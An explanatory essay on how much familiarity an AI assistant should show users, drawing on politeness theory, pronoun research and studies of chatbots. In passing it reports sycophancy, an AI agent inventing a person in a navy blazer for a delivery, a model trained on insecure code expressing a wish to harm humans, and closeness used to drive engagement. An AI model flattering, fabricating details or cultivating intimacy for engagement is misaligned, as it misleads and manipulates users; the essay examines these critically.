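# How Familiar an AI Assistant Should Be with Its Users

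## What familiarity means for an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Its familiarity is the degree of closeness it displays towards the user in the way it answers, whatever their real relationship. Researchers who study conversation between people use the term "social distance" for how close or remote two speakers are, or present themselves as being, so low distance means high familiarity. Anyone who builds an assistant has to decide how much closeness it should display, to whom and when.

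Suppose a user pastes in an email to a landlord and adds, "Can you check this? The heating's been off for four days." A distant reply might be, "The email is clear. State the date on which the heating failed and set a deadline for the repair." A friendly one might be, "Four days without heating sounds miserable. The email is clear. I'd just add the date it failed and a deadline for the repair." An over-familiar one might be, "Ugh, Sam, not AGAIN. And with your mum still in hospital! I hate being cold, so I'm fuming for you. How's the new sofa, by the way? Anyway, we've got this: add the date it died and give him a deadline."

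Every reply gives the same advice, but in the last one the assistant addresses the user by first name and writes casually ("Ugh", the capitals). It also makes small talk about the sofa, talks about itself (hating the cold), claims to share the user's emotion, and brings up a remembered detail, the mother in hospital. Any of these signals can appear without the others, and they may not all have the same effect.

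An assistant is over-familiar when it shows more closeness than the relationship and the task allow, so words that would be ordinary from a sister can be over-familiar from an assistant. In *Relational Agents*, an early attempt to give a computer character social skills, Bickmore and Cassell give the example of a stranger in the street who asks how much money is in your bank account. Even people who seek closeness can object when it comes too quickly. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) describes Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, one of whom complained that "from the very beginning, he didn't maintain the usual distance".

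### Telling familiarity from its neighbours

Bickmore and Cassell use "familiarity" more narrowly, to mean how much two parties have disclosed to each other and how private those disclosures were. The broader sense is more useful for assistants, because a program can write like an old friend in its first sentence, before anyone has disclosed anything.

Warmth is the quality people most easily confuse with familiarity. It is the impression that a speaker is friendly and means well, and a stranger can give it. "I hope the heating is back on soon" is warm, and a pharmacist could say it to a customer she had never met. "Mate, this email's a mess" is familiar but not especially warm.

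Being polite means protecting "face", the public self-image a person wants others to respect. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises the linguists Brown and Levinson's theory, in which a speaker can soften a request or a criticism by affirming the listener or by keeping the imposition small. Keeping the imposition small doesn't bring the speaker and listener closer. "You may wish to consider adding a date" is polite but distant, whereas a close friend would write "stick a date on it" without giving offence.

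*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels or thinks, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. An assistant that notices a user's worry about annoying their landlord and offers gentler wording displays cognitive empathy without any closeness. Saying "I'm fuming for you" displays affective empathy and is much more familiar.

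Human-likeness can also occur in impersonal prose. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 explaining why humans crave sugar. The answer refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as if a human had written it, but reads like a textbook. Conversely, an assistant can describe itself as software and still call the user by a nickname.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, and it is different from familiarity. If Sam's email leaves out the request for a repair, "Your email is excellent" is sycophantic even in a formal tone, while "Sam, you forgot to ask him to fix it" is familiar and honest. But the two are connected. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which sets out a design code for social AI, lists flattery and self-disclosure among the well-known tactics that increase intimacy, and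 it prohibits both deference to mistaken users and unsolicited praise.

### Where an assistant's manner comes from

Nobody writes an assistant's replies in advance, so its manner comes from several stages of training and from the text the model receives before it answers.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. To do that well, it has to be able to continue both a solicitor's letter and an argument between flatmates in the right voice. Marks and colleagues compare the pretrained model to an author who can write many characters. At this point the model can write with any degree of familiarity, and the later stages make some degrees much more likely than others.

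Next, developers fine-tune the model on example answers. If the examples tend to open with a cheerful "Great question!", the model's answers will too. Developers then have people compare alternative answers, and train the model to make the sort they preferred more likely. If those people prefer friendly openings, the model can become friendlier even if no one at the company intended it, though companies often do. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the company's document on how its models should behave, gave the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Anthropic's *The persona selection model* states that the company trains Claude to respond warmly, but adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that its staff would not know how to train it away.

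One explanation, from Marks and colleagues, is that fine-tuning and preference training refine one character, "the Assistant", out of the many that the model learned in pretraining, and that each training example is evidence about what that character is like. Their best support comes from research unrelated to manners, in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm humans. If habits of closeness generalise in a similar way, a developer who rewards the use of first names may also get invented anecdotes. That is an extrapolation, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

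The remaining influences act after training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, so a bank and a games company can build on the same model and give it very different manners. Stored memory works in much the same way, with the software keeping notes from earlier conversations and inserting some of them into the text the model reads. That is how the reply about the heating came to mention Sam's mother. With memory switched off, the same model would have had no information about her.

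### Why theories about people apply to machines

Politeness theory and the psychology of relationships describe human beings, but the traditional reason for applying them to software is a line of experiments from the 1990s known as "computers are social actors". Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University summed up the experiments in *The Media Equation* and concluded that people respond to computers and other media much as they respond to other people.

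The best-known of these experiments tested whether people are polite to a computer. A desktop computer taught each participant some facts, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated the computer on that same machine, and others rated it on an identical one in another room. People tend to give kinder ratings when the person they are rating asks for them, and the computer likewise got higher ratings on the same machine, averaging 5.6 against 4.5. But that comparison had only 20 participants. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure with 132 people in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7.

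Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. That may be right, but the original sample was so small that the result could also have been partly luck, and Heyselaar notes that participants today may assume that the two computers share data. The procedure also deliberately removed social cues. The machine called itself "this computer", never used the participant's name and expressed no emotion, whereas an assistant can do the opposite in all three respects. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects the effect to hold for language models because they are still new and provide richer social cues. That expectation is reasonable but needs separate evidence.

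There is also evidence that people don't treat machines just like people. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 3,552 people played economic games and were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when a language model was involved. Theories about people are therefore better used as a source of hypotheses about assistants, which then need to be tested on assistants.

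The idea that people judge others chiefly by warmth and competence has stood up fairly well to such tests. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) describes competence as the ability to perform tasks and warmth as a reflection of moral and helpful intentions. People judge AI on both without being asked to. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and scored the answers by computer. Most of the metaphors portrayed AI as warm and competent, and between May 2023 and August 2024 their warmth rose by 41% and their human-likeness by 34%.

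A label alone can shift these judgements. The Stanford study *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) told participants that a travel-booking chatbot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. Hired customer-service workers, not a chatbot, typed the replies. They were told to keep the replies emotionally neutral and did not know which label the participant had seen. Among the 140 participants in the main experiment, those who had read a warm label were more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85 on a five-point scale), wrote more and stayed about four minutes longer.

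Competence had the opposite effect. Participants were more eager to keep using the bot after a low-competence label (4.25 against 3.42), presumably because it then did better than they had expected. However, a separate group of 80 people who had not yet used the bots much preferred to try those with competent labels. Warm labels also made people more willing to try a bot.

The study is weakened by its use of a single label for each combination of warmth and competence, since toddlers differ from teenagers in more than warmth. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (2021), a short account by one of the researchers, extends the argument to two Microsoft chatbots built on the same technology. Xiaoice, which the company presented as a sympathetic listener, won millions of users, while the brash Tay attracted abuse. The two also served different countries, so the comparison proves little.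 Still, the original experiment shows people responding to an expectation of warmth when the replies contained no familiarity.

Kadambi and colleagues varied the replies themselves. Their 115 participants, mostly students, held more than 2,000 short exchanges with Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the prompt set the model's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Going from minimal to maximal had these effects on seven-point ratings:

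| Rating | Effect of more warmth | Effect of more competence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | no significant effect |
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Closeness to the AI | +0.76 | +0.41 |

Competence raised trust far more than warmth did, and it even made people feel somewhat closer to the model. Most of warmth's effect came between the minimal and medium levels, and more warmth did not significantly raise any of these three ratings. Among the other participants, who met different levels of empathy, affective empathy raised human-likeness and closeness but not trust. These results suggest that an assistant needs to avoid coldness but gains little from effusiveness, at least with students in brief exchanges who knew they were talking to an AI.

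### How an assistant differs from a human speaker

Even when people respond to an assistant socially, its position is unusual, partly because it talks to so many of them. Cheng and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at more than a billion queries a day by early 2025. At that volume, a mannerism that annoys users in one exchange out of a hundred does so more than ten million times a day. No single manner would suit everyone, either. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) examined how people customise their AI and found that some wanted it to sound less like a robot, while a few found a social style annoying or inappropriate and wanted a tool.

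The shared history is also unusual, because an assistant's memory of a user is a company's record, whereas two friends each carry their own memory of the friendship. Kadambi and colleagues point out that people may confide more in an AI they think of as a friend, even though what they confide goes to a corporation. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots, recommends that users control the memory, because users differ in what they want kept or forgotten.

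An assistant also has no life of its own to disclose. A person who admits to hating the cold reveals something about themselves, but an assistant that says the same is making it up. Models can invent such details without being asked. Marks and colleagues cite a Claude model running a vending business that promised a customer that someone "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie" would make a delivery in person.

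Finally, the company behind the assistant may profit from closeness. According to *AI Gossip* (2025), technology companies want these conversations to feel highly personalised in tone and style as well as in content. A user who enjoys talking to the assistant may stay longer, or pay for a subscription, without getting any more done. Closeness can also increase sales directly. Bickmore and Cassell describe an experiment by Youngme Moon in which a computer made gradually more personal disclosures to its users, who told it more intimate things in return and became more likely to buy a product from it.

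## How politeness theory sets the right distance

Politeness theory explains how people word remarks that might hurt or intrude, which depends partly on the distance between the speakers. It grew out of the idea of face, which the sociologist Erving Goffman set out in *Interaction Ritual* (1967). In any encounter, a person takes what Goffman calls a "line", a view of the situation and of everyone in it, and face is the positive social value they claim by taking it. For example, a user who shows an assistant a business plan is claiming to be someone with a workable idea, so a reply that demolishes the plan also damages that claim.

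Goffman describes face as "on loan" from society because other people can withdraw it. People therefore follow a rule of self-respect, which protects their own face, and a rule of considerateness, which protects everyone else's. Together, these rules lead people to accept how others present themselves, often by paying "temporary lip service" to judgements they don't share. So polite conversation tends towards flattery even when nobody is selling anything. Goffman notes that considerateness can also lead a reluctant customer to buy something just to spare a street salesman's face.

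### The formula and the five strategies

Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, divided face into two wishes. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be left free and not imposed on. Many ordinary remarks threaten one or the other, and Brown and Levinson call these "face-threatening acts". A request threatens negative face because it presses the hearer to do something, and so does an offer, which the hearer has to accept or decline. Criticisms and refusals threaten positive face. An assistant performs a face-threatening act whenever it corrects a user, declines a request or gives advice the user didn't ask for.

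The weight of the threat, W, is a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer. P is the hearer's power over the speaker, which is why people word a complaint to their manager more carefully than the same complaint to a trainee. R is the rank of the imposition, meaning how serious a threat the culture considers that kind of act. Asking for a loan has a much higher R than asking for the time.

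As W rises, the speaker does more to protect the hearer's face. There are five strategies, which Cassell and Bickmore, in *Negotiated Collusion*, illustrate with someone who wants a drink (the bald version is added here):

1. Say it baldly: "Get me a drink."
2. Use positive politeness, which softens the threat by showing closeness: "Hey my friend, get me a drink."
3. Use negative politeness, which shows deference and leaves room to refuse: "Could you bring me a drink?"
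4. Go "off record", which means hinting, so that the speaker can deny having asked: "I'm thirsty."
5. Say nothing.

Brown and Levinson based the model on detailed study of Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and English, and argued that the same principles underlie politeness in every society. Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto, linguists who worked on Japanese, disagreed. They pointed out that a Japanese speaker has to choose between plainer and more polite verb forms even to remark that today is Saturday, which threatens nobody's face. In Ide's account, the speaker is recognising what their social position requires, not pursuing a strategy. Matsumoto also questioned negative face, arguing that Japanese speakers attend more to their place in a group than to being left alone. The theory would treat asking someone to look after you as an imposition, yet in Japanese the request can honour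 the person asked. Haugh (2007) places Matsumoto's criticism among the early attacks on the theory, and those attacks later became much broader.

Defenders reasonably reply that each culture can set its own values for D, P and R, and that Japanese speakers sometimes switch between plain and polite forms for effect mid-conversation. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, argues that part of the dispute comes from confusing the everyday word "politeness" with the technical term. That may settle the argument about definitions, but it doesn't help a developer whose assistant writes Japanese. The assistant shows some distance in nearly every sentence, and the formula gives no guidance for sentences with no threat to soften. Languages with a formal and an informal "you" pose the same problem.

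### Telling a user that a business plan will fail

Using the formula in software requires numbers for D, P and R. Walker, Cahn and Whittaker (1997) supplied them in *Improvising Linguistic Style*, for computer characters meant to choose their own wording. They gave each term a range of 0 to 50, so W runs from 0 to 150. A total of up to 50 produces a bald statement, 51 to 80 positive politeness, 81 to 120 negative politeness, and anything higher a hint, with no range assigned to silence.

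One example comes from the film *Casablanca*, where Victor Laszlo orders two drinks from a waiter. If the two men are old friends, the social distance D might be 4 and the power difference P 0. A request for action has an imposition R of 45, so the total W is 49 and Laszlo says, "Bring us two cointreaux." With slightly more distance he says, "Hey Emil, my man, bring us two cointreaux", and with much more, "You wouldn't want to bring us two cointreaux would you?"

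The same method works for an assistant. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a plan to open a café, and the rent is higher than the expected sales. Bad news about a cherished project is a serious threat, so R is 40 in this example, where all the numbers are invented. The user gives the instructions and can leave at any time, so P is 25. D is 40 for a new user and 10 for someone who has talked to the assistant every day for a year.

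For the new user, W = 40 + 25 + 40 = 105, so the assistant should use negative politeness: "You may know something about these figures that I don't, but the rent looks higher than the sales you expect. On these numbers the café would fail. Would you like to go through them?"

For the long-standing user, W = 10 + 25 + 40 = 75, so the assistant should use positive politeness: "You've put months into this café and I want it to work as much as you do, so let's tackle the big problem. Our rent is higher than our sales. On these numbers we'd go under."

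Both users learn that the café would fail, but at higher values of W they might not. A hint such as "Rent is a struggle for a lot of cafés" could let the user miss the point and sign the lease, and silence certainly would. The strategies are ranked by how well they protect face, not by how well they serve the hearer. Since worse news has a higher R, an assistant that followed the formula mechanically would become vaguer as the danger to the user grew. Brown and Levinson allow for cases where people don't soften a threat at all, such as a shouted warning. An assistant needs a broader exception, because a lease can ruin someone without being an emergency.

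The formula also gives odd results for small matters. If the assistant is only pointing out a misplaced comma, R might be 5. For the new user, W is then 40 + 25 + 5 = 70, which calls for positive politeness, so by the formula the assistant should use familiar wording with a stranger. This happens because the formula adds everything into one total, so a low R can offset a high D. A developer would do better to use D to limit how familiar the wording can be and R to decide how much to soften the message.

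Walker and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are only illustrative and that R should depend on what is said as well as on the type of act. In their scheme, giving information always has an R of 15, whether the information is a shop's opening hours or the user's coming bankruptcy.

### Why familiar language can soften or intrude

In positive politeness, the speaker claims closeness by using a nickname, saying "we", taking an interest in the hearer's life or assuming that they want the same things. If the closeness is real, the claim reminds the hearer of it and the criticism hurts less. If it isn't, the claim is itself a threat, because the speaker has presumed on a relationship the hearer never agreed to. The familiar reply about the café presumes a great deal by bringing up the user's past work, professing a shared hope, and making the assistant a partner in a business where it has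 nothing to lose. Someone who has spent the year asking about invoices might well find that strange, even though the daily contact brought D down to 10.

The linguist Jan Svennevig, whose work Cassell and Bickmore build on, qualifies the formula in two ways. First, the relationship affects what counts as a threat, as well as how much softening a threat needs. Close friends have rights and duties towards each other, so a request that would impose on a stranger can confirm a friendship. Second, polite forms can change the distance between people or, in Svennevig's words, "actively define or redefine the relationship".

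That means D both affects the conversation and is changed by it. When an assistant writes "we've got this" to a new user, it is in effect proposing a lower D. If the user accepts by answering in the same tone, the next familiar remark will be less risky, but a reply like "Just the figures, please" turns the proposal down. A developer can therefore use the formula to decide how to word bad news at a given distance, but not to choose that distance, because the assistant's wording changes it.

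Politeness can't be judged one sentence at a time. According to Haugh, early critics also complained that the theory relied too heavily on single utterances. In an example from Cassell and Bickmore, you are telling an office colleague a highly charged story about someone on the subway, and the colleague asks whether you want a cup of coffee. The offer would be harmless at any other moment, but here it is a snub. Cassell and Bickmore extend the theory's formula to cover bad timing and over-intimate topics. Repetition causes a similar problem for assistants. "That sounds stressful" may be welcome once but can sound mechanical by the sixth reply.

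Svennevig's account partly answers this complaint, since an assistant could revise its estimate of D after every message. But politeness theory was never meant to cover everything people call polite. Locher and Watts (2005) call it a solid and comprehensive theory of facework, but point out that it deals only with softening threats and leaves out both deliberate rudeness and appropriate behaviour that nobody notices. Much of what an assistant writes, such as a recipe or a corrected formula, is of this last kind. The review *Politeness and impoliteness* describes how, over forty years, researchers have moved from studying linguistic forms towards treating politeness as something people negotiate while they interact. An assistant should therefore treat the user's reactions as better evidence than any score it worked out beforehand.

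### Distance and power between a person and an assistant

The café example assumed values for D and P, and the outcome depends heavily on them. Changing only the user's power over the assistant gives these results:

| Power (P) | New user (D = 40) | Long-standing user (D = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | W = 80, positive politeness | W = 50, bald statement |
| 25 | W = 105, negative politeness | W = 75, positive politeness |
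| 50 | W = 130, hint | W = 100, negative politeness |

Any of the three values of P is defensible. The user gives the orders and can end the conversation, which suggests a high P. But the assistant has no job or reputation of its own to lose, and a user who relies on it for tax advice is in a weak position to argue.

Distance (D) is just as hard to apply to an assistant. Cassell and Bickmore quote Brown and Levinson's definition of D as "a symmetric social dimension of similarity/difference", so two people are equally distant from each other. But an assistant with a stored memory may hold a year of details about a user who has learned nothing comparable about it, and a single number may not be able to describe that relationship.

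Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, gave questionnaires to 88 German speakers. Half of them read about pairs of people and the other half about a person and a robot, in roles such as a new colleague or a long-time assistant. One description was of a ten-year-old girl who had grown up with a robot that kept her company and helped with the chores. Participants used sliders to rate how much authority one party had over the other and how close the two were.

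Overall, they gave humans more power over a robot than over another human, and also placed them at a greater distance from it. However, of the twelve comparisons of power or distance across the six roles that appeared in both versions, only four were statistically significant. People had more power over a robot colleague than over a human one, whether new or long-time, and were more distant from a robot that was a long-time colleague or a long-time assistant. In public roles, where the other party was a parking inspector or controlled admission to a restaurant, robots and humans were rated about the same, and people had little power over either.

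The long-time assistant is the most relevant case here. Participants did not rate a person's power over a robot assistant as significantly greater than over a human one, presumably because people already have authority over human assistants. But they did rate the robot as more distant. Long service significantly reduced the distance to a human assistant but not to a robot. If the same holds for software, D should not have fallen from 40 to 10 after a year of daily use in the café example. If D were 30 instead, W for the long-standing user would be 95, and the careful wording meant for a stranger would suit them too.

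This is weak evidence for any particular number. The participants judged invented relationships from the outside, and those relationships involved robots rather than chatbots. A real user may grow closer to a program than an observer would guess. The study does support keeping power and distance as separate terms in the formula, since they were not strongly correlated in any of the relationships.

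For *Should robots be polite?* (2023), the same researchers interviewed 17 German speakers, mostly students, first about manners between people and then about a humanoid robot called Furhat, which they revealed partway through. The interviewees mostly expected the robot to follow rules of politeness in a functional way, but didn't expect the socially motivated politeness that people use with each other. This suggests that an assistant can be courteous without seeming odd, but that friendliness which implies a relationship needs more justification. The interviews took place in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, so expectations may have shifted since.

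### How people react to polite chatbots

Experiments with working chatbots show that deference has risks too. Bowman, Cooney and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots*, had 39 people try three prototypes for recording their mood, which is sensitive and a bit of a nuisance. One chatbot was direct. The other two were polite, but one used many personal pronouns and the other avoided them. Participants saw the personal version as caring, which many found encouraging and some found suspicious. They found the impersonal version too apologetic, and some felt it talked down to them.

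*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) reports a larger experiment on advice that people hadn't asked for. In it, 158 people in the United States each imagined two situations in which they were about to ignore good advice, for example by eating fast food despite high blood pressure or using a hosepipe when they meant to save water. After the participant typed in the plan, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o objected in one of three styles. In the direct style, it gave orders ("You should not buy a new larger television"). In the polite style, it suggested an alternative and left the choice open. In the third style, "verbal leakage", it let a criticism slip and then took it back, as in "splurging on a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase".

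| Measure | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Surprise (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Answers expressing an intention to change | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite style mostly uses negative politeness, which is appropriate under the formula when a stranger questions someone's decision. It did best on every outcome the theory covers, causing the least anger, feeling least like a threat to freedom and persuading the most people. One participant who got the direct version wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing that its advice was correct.

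Politeness made the chatbot boring. People called it "bland", "generic" and "monotone", and one expected to forget what it had written. Politeness theory doesn't account for interest, so it could not have predicted this. Politeness also didn't always protect face, because even a gentle suggestion to eat vegetables implies that the user hadn't thought of it. Some participants found the suggestions patronising, and one compared them to a parent's, much as a participant in the direct group had objected to having "a technological parent".

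Verbal leakage came closest to how a friend talks, and some participants described it that way. One compared it to a sarcastic friend trying to keep them on track. Yet on average, participants felt it threatened their freedom as much as a direct order did. That fits the idea that a stranger who teases is claiming a privilege that belongs to friends, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the style combined casual speech with an extra criticism and either could have caused the offence. None of the three styles was plain positive politeness, so the results don't show how participants would have reacted to a friendly message without the jibe.

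The results also call for caution because the direct version was bossier than an honest assistant needs to be. "Your rent is higher than your sales" is blunt, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do. The situations were imaginary, each chatbot gave its advice only once, and the researchers recorded what people said they would do, not what they did. Even the highest average anger score was well below the middle of the scale.

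One participant's complaint about verbal leakage, "I did not need a lesson on spending", fits the linguist Helen Spencer-Oatey's theory of rapport management better than it fits the idea of face alone. Her theory, which Lumer and Buschmeier summarise, separates threats to face from threats to a person's social rights and to their goals in the conversation, and ties face more closely to identity, worth and dignity. A supporter of Brown and Levinson could fairly reply that an unwanted lesson threatens negative face because it imposes on the hearer. But negative face would then cover both an insult to someone's independence and a simple waste of their time, which need different remedies. If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, the assistant should give it without three sentences of sympathy first, because making the sympathy more deferential would still waste the user's time.

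## First names, pronouns and informal style

A German speaker has to choose between the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie* even to say "You're right" (*Du hast recht* or *Sie haben recht*). Agreeing with someone doesn't risk offending or imposing on them, but the choice of pronoun still shows closeness or distance. English speakers make a similar choice between a first name and a title, or between "Hiya!!" and "Good morning".

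### Power, solidarity and the right to go first

Brown and Gilman (1960), in *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity*, gave the standard account of how people choose between familiar and formal pronouns. They called the familiar pronoun T and the formal one V, after the Latin *tu* and *vos*, and argued that the choice depends on power and solidarity.

Power, which can come from age, wealth or office, leads to unequal pronouns. A master says T to a servant and the servant says V back. Solidarity comes from what two people share, such as a family or a profession, and leads people to use the same pronoun with each other. Two sisters both say T, and two strangers both say V. Power and solidarity can conflict. A customer outranks a waiter, which favours unequal pronouns, but they are also strangers, which favours V on both sides. Brown and Gilman argued that solidarity had come to outweigh power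 in most of these cases in modern Europe.

People who get to know each other may move from mutual V to mutual T, but someone has to propose it. Brown and Gilman say the proposal comes more gracefully from the person with more power, such as the older of two colleagues. A junior who proposes it claims an equality that the senior may not want to grant but would be embarrassed to refuse.

An assistant has little standing to be the first to use the informal "you" (T), because it takes the user's orders, as a waiter does, and has no family or home town in common with anyone. The user can propose T and the assistant can accept, but an assistant that opens with T has skipped the proposal. How much that matters depends on the language. *The Terms of "You(s)"* (Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim, 2022) notes that German speakers use *du* with strangers more readily than French speakers use *tu*, and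 that *du* implies less intimacy.

English lost its familiar pronoun, "thou", and now relies on names to show familiarity. When a head teacher says "Emma" and is called "Mrs Clarke" in return, the difference reflects power. Colleagues call each other by their first names, while a patient and a consultant may call each other "Mr Lewis" and "Dr Shah". Assistants don't fit this pattern well because most of them have one name and no title. A user who types "Thanks, Claude" hasn't offered to be on first-name terms, because there is no more formal name to use. Replying "You're welcome, Sam" may therefore claim more closeness than Sam offered.

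Many languages have more than one level of politeness for "you". *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022), which describes a collection of voice-assistant commands in 51 languages, lists 21 languages with two levels, eight with more than two, and seven in which polite speakers leave the pronoun out altogether.

The choice can extend beyond "you". *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "She is a doctor" in Hindi, which has to be either respectful (*ve chikitsak hain*) or plain (*vaha chikitsak hai*). In Japanese, even the word for "I" gives an impression of the speaker. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), which examined how people perceive ChatGPT when it uses different words for "I", suggests that *watashi* may come across as gender-neutral. *Washi* evoked an older man from the countryside speaking informally.

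### When ChatGPT began using people's names

In April 2025, ChatGPT users began posting screenshots in which it called them by name unprompted. Some said they had never told it their name. According to Economy Middle East, it had previously referred to people as "user".

The user's name also appeared in the reasoning that some ChatGPT models display before they answer. NDTV quotes a user who had seen lines like "Daniel is working through XYZ", although ChatGPT was doing the work. The software developer Simon Willison called the use of names "creepy and unnecessary", and another user compared it to a teacher who keeps calling on the same pupil.

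The cause is unclear. OpenAI had recently extended ChatGPT's memory to draw on past conversations, which could explain the names, but some users reported seeing their names even with memory and personalisation switched off, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian site that relayed a TechCrunch report. OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's questions by the time of that report. A model can't reliably produce a name that is missing from the text it reads, so if those users were right, the software was probably inserting the name from their account details, though this is only an inference.

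The objections had different causes and need different remedies. Some people were alarmed that ChatGPT had a name they had never knowingly given it. In *Stop using my personal name*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user with memory switched on found their full name appearing in answers and asked whether their credit card and phone number would be next. The user had looked for a setting and found none. They needed to know where the name had come from and how to remove it, so a more formal tone would not have helped.

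Other people objected to the repetition. B2B News (2025) cites an article in which a psychiatric clinic in Dubai says that using someone's name signals acceptance but can seem artificial or even manipulative if overdone. This is the clinic's opinion, not an experimental result, but it fits the remark about the teacher. An assistant can avoid the problem by using the name less, perhaps only in a greeting.

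A user may also object to a closeness they never agreed to, even if they supplied their name and the assistant used it only once. B2B News compares the assistant to a toaster, which nobody expects to address them by name. Brown and Gilman's account applies most directly to this complaint, because the user never gave permission for the closeness.

The line "Daniel is working through XYZ" in an assistant's displayed reasoning is a different problem, because it refers to Daniel instead of addressing him. It also seems to credit him with the assistant's work. A developer could avoid this by keeping names out of displayed reasoning.

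None of this shows how many users minded being called by name, since those who liked it had little reason to post about it. Ollier and colleagues cite earlier research in which a chatbot that used first names seemed more polite and thoughtful, though they add that this may depend on culture.

### How people react to formal and informal pronouns

People also have to decide how to address the assistant. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that the MASSIVE dataset could show how people adapt their language for a machine. However, their figures on politeness count languages, not how often translators chose each form, and the commands were adapted from English by professional translators rather than collected from users. If the German commands mostly used *du*, that would show how translators expect people to talk to a device, which is weaker evidence than recordings of real requests.

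The evidence on how people react to the pronoun a chatbot uses for them is better. In September 2019, Ollier and colleagues had 284 people in French- and German-speaking Switzerland click through the opening exchanges with Mia, a health chatbot based on a Swiss insurer's prototype. The versions differed only in the pronoun. Participants then rated which form they would prefer, from 1 (informal) to 11 (formal). French speakers averaged 7.18 and German speakers 4.72, and neither age nor gender made a significant difference.

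Their ratings of Mia did not follow these preferences. Neither pronoun got higher ratings overall in either language, and the pronoun's effect depended on the combination of the participant's language, age and gender. The table shows how willingness to recommend Mia, on a ten-point scale, changed with every ten years of age.

| Participants | Informal (*tu* or *du*) | Formal (*vous* or *Sie*) |
|---|---|---|
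| French-speaking women | −0.67 | +0.68 |
| French-speaking men | +0.06 | −0.55 |
| German-speaking women | −0.27 | +0.14 |
| German-speaking men | −0.69 | +0.21 |

On these figures, a 65-year-old German-speaking man whom Mia called *du* would give a score about 2.8 points lower than a 25-year-old man. When Mia used *Sie*, age made little difference. Older French-speaking women responded much better to *vous* than to *tu*, but the pattern was reversed for French-speaking men.

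Ollier and colleagues conclude that designers should personalise the pronoun. This is hard to do, because an assistant usually doesn't know a user's age or gender, and guessing them from the user's writing would itself be presumptuous. The pattern may also be unreliable, because two pronouns, two languages and two genders make eight groups, with an average of about 35 people in each, and complicated interactions found in small groups often fail to replicate.

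German speakers leaned towards *du* when asked which pronoun they preferred, but older men whom Mia addressed as *du* rated Mia lower, while *Sie* did not put off any group much. A developer who relied only on a survey of preferences would therefore have chosen the riskier pronoun. Participants saw only Mia's introduction, however, so the findings concern first impressions.

The setting can also reverse the effect within one language. In *Second person pronouns in HR communication*, De Hoop, Levshina and Segers showed 172 Dutch speakers emails from fictitious recruiters. Readers slightly preferred the formal pronoun, whatever their age and whether the email invited or rejected them. In *Can You Make a Difference?*, a study of Dutch advertising slogans, people liked the advertisements better with the informal pronoun. A recruiter's power to refuse an applicant a job may explain the difference,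 since an advertiser has no such power over a shopper. A general-purpose assistant may suggest a recipe in one message and assess a benefits claim in the next, so one pronoun may not suit all its work.

### When casual writing helps and when it backfires

Casual writing, like a familiar pronoun, can raise the question of whether the writer knows the reader well enough to use it. In *Don't pretend to be my friend!*, Gretry, Horváth and colleagues (2017) found that when companies wrote to people on social media, an informal style increased trust in brands people already knew and reduced trust in brands they didn't. They found that this was because people considered informality appropriate only from a brand they knew.

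*140 Characters Can Make or Break Your Brand*, in strategy+business, describes three experiments with real and invented brands. The informal style included exclamation marks and emojis, while the formal one had full sentences and many pleases and thank-yous. Smaller changes in wording can matter too. *We Are Not the Same as You and I* compared "we" with "you and the brand" in four experiments and found that "we" could either improve or worsen people's attitudes to real companies.

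It isn't obvious how the rule about strangers applies to an assistant. Someone opening ChatGPT for the first time has probably heard of it but has never talked to it. Gretry and colleagues tested whether people knew the company, which is different from having talked with an assistant before.

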